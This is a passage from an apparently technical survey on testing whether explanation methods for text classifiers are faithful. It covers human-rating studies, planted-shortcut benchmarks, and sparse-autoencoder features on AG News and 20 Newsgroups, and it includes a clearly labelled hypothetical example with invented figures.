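*When Stability meets Sufficiency* gives one explanation, for a post that retells a story about a soldier, a bullet and a pregnancy, that consists of nine words and word stems, including "anesthet", "instrument", "medic" and "pregnant". The post belongs to the medicine group, but the network chose Christianity. Anyone guessing the network's choice from these words would say medicine, so the explanation would fail a guessing test even if the nine words really were enough for the network to choose Christianity.

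Asking people which explanation they prefer does not remove the problem. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) reports that people preferred the explanations of networks that had learned to pay attention to words marked by humans. We can't tell from this preference whether the training changed what the networks used or only made the highlighted words look more familiar. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, also found biases in how people rated explanations.

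### When people are the right judges

Explanations are for people, so a faithful one that nobody can use is of limited value. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni separate three purposes and give each its own test:

- To see whether explanations reveal a model's behaviour, people compare the explanations of two classifiers and pick the more reasonable classifier.
- To see whether they justify a prediction, people guess the predicted class from three highlighted words or phrases.
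- To see whether they help with uncertain predictions, people see the evidence for and against the predicted class, along with its probability, and decide which class is correct.

The researchers used product reviews and abstracts of papers in computer science, mathematics and physics. The abstracts are the closer match to newsgroups, because individual keywords probably suffice to classify them. A confident correct answer scored 1 and a confident wrong one −1, with half a point either way for answers given without confidence. These are the average scores for the abstracts:

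| Evidence chosen by | Revealing behaviour | Justifying a prediction | Uncertain predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME, words | 0.03 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| LRP, words | −0.03 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Random words | −0.11 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

LIME was by far the best method for justifying predictions but was of no use for investigating uncertain ones. Whether LIME is better than LRP therefore depends on the purpose. An explanation meant to justify a decision to a user should be plausible, among other things, but a plausible explanation that is unfaithful would still mislead the user.

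No method revealed behaviour well, whereas workers in the LIME study readily picked the better of two newsgroup classifiers. The weaker classifier may explain the difference. For the abstracts, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni trained it on a single subfield per class, such as quantum physics for physics. It had probably learned sensible but overly narrow words, which are much harder to recognize as a fault than "Posting". Features unrelated to classifier quality also influenced participants. They tended to prefer the explanation with more highlighted text, and some penalized phrases that began or ended in an odd place.

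### Separating plausibility from faithfulness

Nguyen included random highlights, as did Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni. These show how much people can work out without a real explanation, and an explanation method should get credit only for what it adds to that baseline. Workers in Nguyen's study could work out a lot because they could read the post. When she replaced eight of the ten highlighted words in film reviews with random ones, workers still guessed correctly for 74% of the positive reviews that the network had classified correctly, compared with 94% for the intact explanation.

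Misclassified texts are another control, because people can't succeed on them just by recognizing the topic. Half of the texts in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study were misclassified. When people guessed the predicted class of abstracts, LIME scored 0.75 on the correctly classified ones and 0.64 on the misclassified ones, while the words chosen by LRP scored 0.36 and 0.16. The newsgroup network in Nguyen's study made only 44 mistakes on the test set, including nine Christian posts classified as atheist, so that study had few posts for this control.

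Neither control detects a method that uses only word counts to pick words typical of the predicted class, and such a method could also do well on hybrid documents. Researchers could show words chosen this way to another group of participants. If that group guessed as well as the people who saw LIME's words, success with LIME's words would not be evidence that LIME is faithful.

It might be better to ask participants what the classifier would do if the post changed. In the example from the LIME blog post, deleting "Host" and "NNTP" changed the prediction from atheism to Christianity. Participants could see an explanation of the original prediction and say whether the prediction would change if the header were deleted. An explanation that highlighted "Host" and "NNTP" would suggest that it would change, while one full of words about religion would suggest the opposite. The researchers could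 then delete the header and run the classifier again to check the participants' answers.

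## Planted shortcuts: tests in which the right answer is known

Suppose an alt.atheism post contains "edu", "keith" and "atheists", all good clues to its newsgroup. A classifier might rely mainly on one of them or a little on each, so if one explanation method ranks "edu" first and another ranks "keith" first, word counts can't show which is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut. They add an invented word to the training data, make it determine the label, and confirm that the classifier has learned the rule. A faithful explanation method should then rank the invented word first.

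### How much does a classifier rely on a natural shortcut?

Film reviews show that a classifier can rely only partly on a natural shortcut. Some IMDB reviews include a rating such as "8/10", which gives away the verdict. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to tell positive from negative reviews. It was based on BERT, a neural language model already trained on a large amount of general text. They then changed the ratings in 100 test reviews and counted how many predictions flipped.

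| Change to the rating | Predictions that flipped |
| --- | --- |
| Remove it | 9% |
| Subtract it from 10, so that 1 becomes 9 | 34% |
| Set it to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38% |

The classifier clearly used the ratings, but even the most misleading rating left 62% of the predictions unchanged, so in many reviews the other words must have outweighed it. For any single review, nobody knows whether a faithful explanation should rank the rating first or tenth.

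This makes it hard to score explanation methods. Pezeshkpour and colleagues counted how often a number from 1 to 10 was among a method's top five tokens (the words and word fragments into which BERT splits a text). A number was in the top five in 78% of the reviews for integrated gradients and 64% for plain gradients. In the other 22% of reviews, integrated gradients may have been wrong, or five other tokens may really have mattered more.

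### Planting a rule

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues; preprint 2021, conference paper 2022) gives an example of explanation methods disagreeing. For one sentence about a film, the gradient norm ranked "eastwood" highest of all the words, gradient times input ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients placed it somewhere in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names would not know what to conclude from these rankings.

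Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut and invent tokens that do not occur in the dataset.
2. Copy some training texts at random, insert the tokens at random positions and set each label by the rule. Add the copies to the original training data, which makes it 20% larger.
3. Make a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
4. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same kind on the original data.
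5. Check that the first classifier follows the rule and that the second can't predict the labels.
6. Explain the first classifier's predictions and see how highly each method ranks the planted tokens.

The researchers used three types of shortcut.

| Type | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Single token | One invented token means label 0, another means label 1 |
| Token in context | The same, but only if a third invented token is also present |
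| Ordered pair | Both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label |

In a blog post about the paper, also called *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Filippova and Ebert (2022) illustrate the ordered pair with the nonsense words "zeroa" and "onea". The text "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes first. If "onea" is missing, the text keeps its original positive label. The researchers also scattered single tokens over ordinary training texts without changing the labels, so that a lone token would predict nothing. The two-token rules imitate natural shortcuts like "3 out of 10", in which "3" means little by itself.

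### Did the classifier learn the rule?

Bastings and colleagues planted each type of shortcut in three datasets. SST2 contains excerpts from film reviews, about 20 tokens long, and the IMDB reviews are about ten times longer. The third dataset contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. The researchers trained a BERT classifier and an LSTM for each combination of shortcut and dataset.

On the test sets with shortcuts, the classifiers trained with the planted shortcuts were right at least 99.7% of the time. The classifiers trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, so the ordinary words in those texts did not help predict the labels, and only the planted tokens can explain the difference. Accuracy on the unmodified test sets fell by no more than 0.6 points on average, so the classifiers trained with shortcuts could still do their original task.

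High accuracy shows that the tokens determine the decision, but it may leave open whether they matter more than every other word. Bastings and colleagues therefore also used test sets in which the shortcut always contradicted the text's original label. A classifier can get these right only if the planted tokens override everything else in the text. The results were very similar.

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this protocol as valuable because it provides a controlled ground truth for what the model relies on, which words marked by people cannot provide. The score would not change if an annotator had left "zeroa" unmarked, as the annotator of the electronics post did with "Kolstad".

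### Scores for BERT and the LSTM

The main measure is precision at k, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut:

precision at k = Σ (planted tokens among the top k) / (k × number of texts)

The sum runs over all test texts. Suppose a method ranks "zeroa" and "fun" highest in one text, and "zeroa" and "onea" highest in another. It has found one planted token in the first and two in the second, so its precision is (1 + 2) / (2 × 2) = 0.75. With a single-token shortcut, the measure is the same as pointing game accuracy, except that the researchers know which token the method should find.

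The table gives the precision for three of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

| Method | BERT, SST2, single token | BERT, SST2, ordered pair | BERT, IMDB, token in context | LSTM, SST2, single token | LSTM, SST2, ordered pair | LSTM, IMDB, token in context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
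| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients from a placeholder token | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The simplest possible shortcut is a single token that determines the label. On BERT, gradient times input failed to rank that token first in 71% of the short texts. Integrated gradients did no better when it started from a vector of zeros, and using 1,000 steps instead of 100 didn't help. It improved when it started from BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word, perhaps because a vector of zeros is unlike anything BERT has learned to process.

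The gradient norm, which many researchers considered too crude because it has no sign, was the best method for BERT. But its success depends on using the norm, rather than the mean, to combine a token's gradients into one number. If a token had only two gradients, 3 and −3, their mean would be 0, while their norm would be √(9 + 9) ≈ 4.24. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who took the mean, found single planted tokens in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time. This is probably part of the reason, but the mean scored 0.41 in Bastings and colleagues' own test, so something else must have differed too.

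On the LSTM, the gradient norm found single tokens in the film reviews but usually only one token of a pair. Gradient times input did well on single tokens and ordered pairs in all three datasets. It did badly on the context shortcut in IMDB, where finding both tokens required going down an average of 212 places in its ranking. Bastings and colleagues suspect that gradients are less noisy in BERT because its residual connections let values bypass a layer. They trained only one classifier per combination, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

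The gradient norm's success seems to contradict its score of 0.25 on the newsgroup LSTM in the hybrid-document test. Differences between the tasks may partly explain this. A planted token outweighs everything else in its text, so there is little strong evidence against the label that an unsigned method could confuse with it. A newsgroup post about astronauts' health contains strong evidence for both sci.space and sci.med, which an unsigned method can't separate. Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for checking whether a simple combination of tokens could determine a BERT classifier's output. Their results support that use, but they don't support using the norm to find which words count for or against sci.space.

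### Actors' names as shortcuts

Many natural shortcuts are ordinary names, which are harder to recognize than nonsense tokens. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts. They could control how often a name occurred and how consistently it appeared with one label, then study how the language model processed it.

Eshuijs and colleagues traced the shortcut to particular attention heads, which pass information between tokens in a text. These heads moved the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. They then built head-based token attribution, an explanation method that traces such early decisions back to the tokens that caused them. They also switched off the heads involved to reduce the shortcut's effect, much as the *FIND* experiment disabled features of newsgroup networks. Switching off a head also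 tests the explanation, since it should make little difference if the head doesn't carry the shortcut.

The researchers also applied their method to negative reviews without a planted name. In one that ends with "Rating: 4/10", the top token was "10" (score 0.869), which looks like the natural rating shortcut again. In another, the top token was "bless" (score 0.179), while LIME chose "then". Nothing was planted in this review, so there is no way to tell from the two answers which is better.

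Like the names of newsgroup posters, actors' names are real words that a reader might take for relevant content. An actor's name belongs in a film review, just as "sternlight" seemed to belong in a post about cryptography. "Henry" and "Kolstad" each occurred mostly, but not only, in one newsgroup, so experiments with imperfect shortcuts are closer to the newsgroup data than experiments with a token that always predicts the right label.

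Posters' names appear alongside other clues, so a classifier can still use "caltech" and "Schneider" if "keith" is removed. When researchers insert an actor's name into otherwise unrelated reviews, no such clues accompany it, so its effect is easier to isolate.

### A hypothetical test on the religion pair

The protocol would be easy to apply to the stripped version of the religion pair. All results in this example are invented. The researchers choose the tokens "qalix" for alt.atheism and "vodrem" for soc.religion.christian, after checking that neither occurs in the collection.

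The training set has 1,079 posts, so an extra 20% means 216 altered copies. The researchers insert "qalix" into 108 of them and "vodrem" into the other 108, and label each copy by its token. About half of the copies then have labels that contradict their content, such as a post about the resurrection labelled alt.atheism. For the test, the researchers copy each of the 717 test posts and insert one of the two tokens, chosen at random, into each copy.

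They train one BERT classifier with the altered copies and one without.

| Test posts | Classifier trained with planted tokens | Classifier trained without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary stripped posts | 80% | 81% |
| Copies with a planted token | 99.7% | 50% |

The check succeeds, so the researchers can compare explanation methods. If LIME ranks the planted token, "qalix", first in 703 of the 717 copies and gradient times input does so in 215, their precisions are 0.98 and 0.30. Names that remain after the stripping don't invalidate the comparison, because "qalix" outweighs them as well.

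The check can also fail. If the researchers planted an ordered pair and used a bag-of-words classifier, the classifier would receive the same input for both orders and would be right about half the time on the copies. An explanation that left out the pair would then be correct.

Explaining the second classifier's predictions on the same copies would be a useful addition. That classifier learned nothing about "qalix", so a good method should rarely rank the token first. A method that often did so might be ranking words highly because they are unusual, and its high score on the first classifier would then be weaker evidence of its accuracy.

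### Why weaker shortcuts are harder to score

"Qalix" is a much stronger clue than any poster's name. To make it more natural, the researchers could insert it into 60 of the original training posts, 48 of them from alt.atheism, without changing their labels. Then 80% of the posts containing the token would be from alt.atheism, making it about as reliable a clue as "henry" is for sci.space.

They would also need a graded measure of reliance on the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score. They take inputs that the classifier does not assign to the shortcut's class, add the shortcut and measure what share switch to that class. In their image experiments, a model counted as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every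 class and shortcut.

Suppose the new classifier assigns 420 test posts to soc.religion.christian, and adding "qalix" moves 126 of them to alt.atheism. The spurious score is 126/420 = 0.30, so the classifier uses the token, but the token does not always determine the prediction. In the other 294 posts, words like "church" outweigh "qalix", and nobody knows where a faithful ranking should place it. As planted shortcuts become more natural, the right answer becomes harder to know, which is the problem they were meant to solve.

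The researchers could still avoid exact rankings by training several classifiers on data in which "qalix" indicates the correct class 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. If the spurious score rises from one classifier to the next, the token's relevance should generally rise too.

A planted single token also has no substitutes. Omitting one word at a time will easily find "qalix", but it can miss "Posting" and "Host" if either alone is enough for the classifier. Newsgroup posts contain many such redundant clues, so a method's success with one invented token is little evidence of how it would handle them.

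### Looking for a shortcut nobody has named

In all these tests, the researchers know which token to look for, unlike somebody who inspects a new classifier. Adebayo and colleagues studied this difference with three artificial signals in images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and only some learned in advance what the possible shortcuts were. The table shows the median answers.

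| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Model with shortcut, not warned | Normal model, warned | Model with shortcut, warned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. With both methods, people who had not been warned rated the defective model one point lower than the normal one, so the explanations may have made them more cautious. But their median rating of 3 was neutral, and only people who were both warned and shown TCAV explanations rejected the model. TCAV can reveal a shortcut only if someone thinks to test for it.

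The LIME study was more encouraging, since its workers had no warning about "Posting" or "Host" and still chose the better classifier. Words may be easier to judge than heatmaps. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, while a blurred background covers much of an image and has no name. The workers also had a second classifier for comparison. A shortcut like "sternlight" would be a fairer comparison with the blur.

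Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations often contain information about unknown shortcuts, but that people can't see it. They trained 100 image models with a planted signal and 100 without it, then trained another classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model it came from. Given heatmaps from models it had not seen before, this classifier was right 80% of the time when the signal was a small square and 72% when it was noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. However, it had learned from 70 models with the same planted signal, so the result shows that the explanations contain the information, but not that anyone could find it without such examples.

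Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried to make unfamiliar shortcuts in text data easier to notice. Their method finds the training texts that most influenced a prediction and highlights the important words in them. An ordinary explanation can highlight only words in the text being classified. For instance, if a classifier chose Christianity for a web page because the page had no header, LIME could not highlight "Posting", but influential training posts might contain it. The researchers reported previously unknown artefacts this way, including punctuation marks in a hate speech dataset. The method still needs suitable test texts, which they describe as the biggest challenge. Its final step is to change a suspected artefact and see whether the predictions change.

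*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) takes a more automated approach. A large language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, written as small programs that return true or false, such as whether a text contains a certain word. The method uses statistical tests to select the patterns that predict a label. A language model then rewrites texts to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's output changes.

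They tested this on a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns that predicted the label, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar model trained more extensively, on six. One pattern, with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10, but the test did not find that either model relied on it. The odds ratio is the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For "Posting" and alt.atheism, the training counts give (231/2) / (249/597), or about 277. Even a ratio this high describes only the data and does not show that a classifier relies on the word, which is why it was worth deleting "Host" and "NNTP" in the LIME blog post.

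None of the patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test on film reviews counted as a shortcut. Words of praise predicted a positive label, but the classifier's output barely changed when the review was rewritten to express the same opinion without them. A bag-of-words newsgroup classifier might react differently. Replacing "orbit" with "path around the Earth" would remove a useful clue, so the test would count "orbit" as a shortcut even though the word is about the topic. Someone would still have to judge the words on the final list.

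The method can also miss patterns such as a regular poster's style of arguing, which is much harder to express as a true-or-false rule than the presence of a word like "sternlight". When several patterns occur in the same text, the language model removes them together. If "keith" and "caltech" disappear in one edit, the change in the classifier's output is at most an upper limit on what either word contributed.

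## Explanations of language models tested on topic datasets

In most of the tests so far, an explanation was a list of words from the text. When the classifier is a large pretrained language model like BERT, researchers often use the model's internal features to explain its decision instead. Such a model can treat "shuttle" differently in "space shuttle" and "airport shuttle". A relevance score for the word doesn't show which meaning the model used, but an internal feature that is active only for spacecraft would.

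Such features are hard to find. A language model represents each token by hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts these numbers into a longer list made up almost entirely of zeros.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let h be the language model's list of numbers for one token at some layer, its hidden state. The autoencoder turns h into feature values z and then tries to rebuild h from them:

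z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ removes weak or negative values. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt state ĥ, and the tables W and lists b are what the autoencoder learns. In the version with an explicit penalty, which *Position* (2025), a paper on discovering unknown concepts, describes, it learns them by minimizing

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

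The reconstruction term, ‖h − ĥ‖², is small when the rebuilt state is close to the original. The sparsity term, weighted by λ, adds up the feature values.

Suppose a hidden state is (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0) for spaceflight, (0, 1) for illness and (0.6, 0.8) for astronauts' health. It can rebuild the state exactly with spaceflight at 3 and illness at 4, or with astronauts' health at 5. If λ is 0.1, the sparsity term is 0.7 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second. An autoencoder without the third feature would represent the same state as spaceflight plus illness. The features therefore depend on the autoencoder's size and settings as well as on the language model.

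Many recent autoencoders drop the penalty and keep the k largest feature values, setting the rest to zero. Both studies of news classifiers below use this top-k version.

### Tying a feature to a predicted class

The simplest way to connect a feature with a class is to count how often they occur together. If a feature is active in 200 articles and the classifier assigns 190 of them to Sports, the rate is 95%. A finer measure is the feature's average value in one class divided by its average over all texts. If there are four classes of equal size, and the feature averages 0.6 in Sports and 0.1 in each of the others, its overall average is 0.225 and its score for Sports is 0.6 / 0.225 ≈ 2.7.

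Neither number measures whether the classifier used the feature. To test that, researchers set the feature to zero, rebuild the hidden state, run the remaining layers and see whether the prediction changes. This is the same idea as deleting "Host" and "NNTP" from a post.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's relevance scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features. For a linear classifier, the scores correlated weakly with how much the features mattered (0.26), and their correlation with the direction of the effect was indistinguishable from zero (−0.05). The classifier's own weights correlated better with direction (0.41).

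### Twenty concepts from a news classifier

Researchers now rarely use 20 Newsgroups for this work, and the usual topic dataset is AG News. It has 120,000 training texts and 7,600 test texts, divided equally among World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Each text is a headline with a short description.

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, used AG News along with three datasets of film reviews and tweets. They prepared seven language models for each task, from BERT with 110 million parameters to a Llama model with 8 billion. On AG News, the models classified 89% to 95% of the test texts correctly. The researchers then extracted 20 features from each model with their own method, ClassifSAE, and four others.

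ClassifSAE adds a small linear classifier and a penalty on frequently active features to a top-k autoencoder. The classifier learns to reproduce the language model's predictions from some of the features, which encourages the autoencoder to concentrate task-relevant information in those features. If a feature is active in more than a tenth of the texts, the penalty applies to its activations outside the tenth where its values are highest, which is 50 texts in a batch of 500. The loss term for reproducing the predictions has 100 times the weight of either of the other terms.

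The table gives the lowest and highest results on AG News across the seven models.

| Method | Predictions kept after rebuilding | Predictions changed by removing one feature | Coherence | Texts in which a feature is active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICA | 96–100% | 0.6–3.3% | 0.06–0.07 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 89–100% | 0.8–13.3% | 0.12–0.14 | 21–26% |
| HI-Concept | 99–100% | 7.1–81.3% | 0.08–0.12 | 26–64% |
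| Ordinary top-k autoencoder | 93–100% | 0.3–10.6% | 0.07–0.13 | 19–50% |
| ClassifSAE | 96–99% | 14.3–24.3% | 0.14–0.16 | 8–10% |

ICA (independent component analysis) splits the hidden states into statistically independent parts. ConceptSHAP looks for concepts that preserve the predictions, and HI-Concept also trains them to have large effects. The third column includes only texts in which the removed feature was active. Coherence is the average similarity between those texts, as measured by a separate language model.

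HI-Concept had the largest effects on four of the seven models and ClassifSAE on the other three. HI-Concept's training directly rewards large effects, so its good results on this measure are expected. ClassifSAE had the most coherent features on every model, and on Llama it trained in 14 minutes, compared with 84 for HI-Concept. The results come from one random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

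The ordinary autoencoder's low scores may be partly due to redundancy, since removing one of several overlapping features does little, just as removing "Posting" may do little while "Host" is still there. Le Bail and colleagues ran a further test on one model, removing a growing share of the features associated with a class. Removing the ordinary autoencoder's features had little effect at first, but once all of a class's features were gone, accuracy fell about as much as with ClassifSAE.

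The coherence scores warrant more caution. A feature active in 8% to 10% of AG News articles covers at most two fifths of one class, and articles in such a narrow group tend to resemble one another. Articles selected only for containing the word "quarterback" would probably score well too.

One of the examples closely resembles the header words in alt.atheism. An article reports that Lithuania beat the United States 94–90 in Olympic basketball, but the language model Pythia-1B classified it as World. ClassifSAE found three active features. Two were associated with Sports, and the third, associated with World, responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the tag of the news agency Agence France-Presse. Le Bail and colleagues think the tag probably occurs often in World articles. This diagnosis is convincing, whereas HI-Concept's features did not help explain the mistake. Deleting the tag and running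 the classifier again would show whether the prediction depended on it. Counting "(AFP)" in the training articles of each class would show, without any autoencoder, whether the tag was a useful shortcut.

### Browsing thousands of features

A person can read through twenty features, but with thousands they need a way to choose which ones to look at. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for this called SAEfarer. It demonstrates the tool on a BERT classifier for AG News, using an autoencoder with 6,144 features, of which eight can be active for any one token.

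For each feature, SAEfarer builds a confusion matrix, a table of true and predicted classes, from the articles in which the feature is active. Users choose a combination, such as Sci/Tech articles that the model classifies as Business, and the tool ranks the features by how often that combination occurs. The researchers' examples include features for sports statistics, hostages, Nintendo consoles and the first number in a match score.

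A feature for the Space Shuttle shows how such features can differ from a keyword. Its highest values are all on phrases like "space shuttle atlantis". At lower values it also activates on "probe passing venus", which a search for "shuttle" would miss, and on "shuttled" in a World article unrelated to space. Anyone who looked only at the strongest examples would think the feature more precise than it is. SAEfarer's rankings count strong and weak activations alike, so they include such stray cases.

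Kerrigan and colleagues tested the tool with five PhD students who worked on interpretability and already knew about sparse autoencoders. Each explored the news classifier for 30 minutes. They liked the rankings and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100, but some found features that made no sense or whose behaviour they couldn't reproduce with their own text. When a feature had a high error rate, the snippets on screen were sometimes too short for the students to tell whether the model or the label was wrong.

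The pilot had no comparison group and no known fault for the students to find, so it is evidence about the tool's usability, not about whether the tool leads people to true explanations. Kerrigan and colleagues state that their rankings show correlation, not causation.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results from a much larger comparison. They collected 113 two-class tasks, three of them from AG News, and for each task trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a label from a language model's hidden states. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B.

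Kantamneni and colleagues trained ordinary probes on the hidden state of the last token, using logistic regression, nearest neighbours, a small neural network and two other methods. For each sparse-autoencoder probe, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

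To imitate a practitioner's choice, they picked the best method for each task on validation data and measured it on test data, once with only the ordinary probes available and once with the autoencoder probes added. When data were plentiful and balanced, they chose an autoencoder probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding these probes also didn't help when data were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, the autoencoder probes did no better than logistic regression on wrongly labelled training data, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

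A feature that had seemed to represent the idea of a living room turned out to respond mainly to the English keywords. It had an AUC of 0.99 at telling whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room", but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French.

The autoencoders did find faults in two datasets. In one, the task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT's, and a feature with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, which is a spurious cue of the same sort as "Posting". But when the researchers ran their ordinary logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so it would have led them to the same discovery.

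The other dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or not. A feature that responded to ungrammatical text was often active on sentences labelled "grammatical", and many of those sentences looked ungrammatical. Logistic regression picked out such sentences too. Three large language models then judged 1,000 sentences, and their majority judgement contradicted 25% of the labels. That figure depends on the three models being reliable, and an earlier check with human judges had found 13% disagreement.

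The feature's one advantage was that it agreed with the three models more often than logistic regression did on the sentences with disputed labels. This is probably because a classifier with a single feature has very little capacity to learn the labels' mistakes.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can make a method look better than it is. When an autoencoder probe used the highest value of each feature across the whole text, it beat the ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of the tasks in a sample of 60. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, that share fell to 8.7%.

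### Would a word list do as well?

All the ordinary probes in that comparison use the language model's hidden states. The four baselines used by Le Bail and colleagues did not include a bag-of-words classifier, which is an even simpler alternative for topic data. A feature that is active whenever an article contains "coach", "season" or "playoff" may provide no more information than a list of those words.

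The following invented counts for 7,600 test articles show one way to check. The word list has ten sports words, and each percentage is the share of articles that the language model assigns to Sports.

| | Article contains a listed word | Article contains none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature active | 950 articles, 98% | 50 articles, 90% |
| Feature inactive | 650 articles, 96% | 5,950 articles, 4% |

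If an article contains a listed word, knowing about the feature raises the share assigned to Sports only from 96% to 98%. The feature looks excellent overall because the model assigns almost all of the 1,000 articles in the first row to Sports, but it is informative in just 50 articles. A researcher should read those 50, where the feature may have picked up a team's name or a description of a match without the usual vocabulary.

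A feature that only duplicates a word list can still be a faithful explanation, since the language model may have learned to detect those words. The baseline instead tests whether the autoencoder has revealed something a simpler method would have missed. It should therefore include an additive classifier trained on word counts, whose weights are directly readable, and researchers should compare the classifier's top words with the features.

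Interpretable features don't prove that a language model has learned anything. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on language models with random weights also produced interpretable features. A model with random weights still receives different numbers for "goalie" and "orbit", so some of its features can separate hockey from space.

### Recent work on 20 Newsgroups itself

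A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no paper that uses 20 Newsgroups to test explanations of a language model's classifications. The dataset's class names may be one reason. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent work on classification with large language models has largely overlooked the dataset because these names are not descriptive. A model asked to choose a class name has to interpret labels such as "comp.os.ms-windows.misc", so the paper replaced them with clearer ones.

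Work on explanations has moved from 20 Newsgroups to other datasets. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) runs word-deletion tests on AG News and reviews, and *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) uses AG News to compare methods that classify texts through named concepts. The hybrid document test of Poerner and colleagues, originally built from newsgroup posts, is still used with other texts. *B-cos LM* (2025) uses a standardized version, which measures how much of the positive relevance for each class falls on the segment that belongs to that class.

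The papers that do use 20 Newsgroups have other aims. *Beyond Top Words* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on language-model representations of the posts to find topics, and *ISBC* compresses each text into typically 16 yes-or-no features without using the labels. In *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025), a language model proposes and describes topics for the posts. The descriptions explain the topics but not why a classifier assigned a post to one of them.

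Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) come closest to a test with a known answer in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*. They simulated a treatment that was more likely for posts on certain topics, and an outcome that depended on both the treatment and the topic, with a true treatment effect of 2. Simply comparing treated and untreated posts gives the wrong answer because it mixes in the effect of the topic, so a method has to recover the topic from the text and adjust for it.

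This experiment did compare the autoencoder with a bag-of-words method, a topic model. The table shows the average error when the hidden topic was computers. Matching compares treated posts with similar untreated ones, and double machine learning predicts the treatment and the outcome from the text.

| Text represented by | Error with matching | Error with double machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
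| Topic model on word counts | 0.115 | 0.066 |
| All autoencoder features | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 0.031 | 0.060 |

Without adjustment, the error was 0.153. The autoencoder features were better in every comparison, but much of their lead disappeared with double machine learning, leaving the selected features only slightly ahead of the word counts. Zhong and colleagues show that the features contain useful information about topics, but their experiment doesn't test whether a classifier relied on them.

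### Has the model already read the posts?

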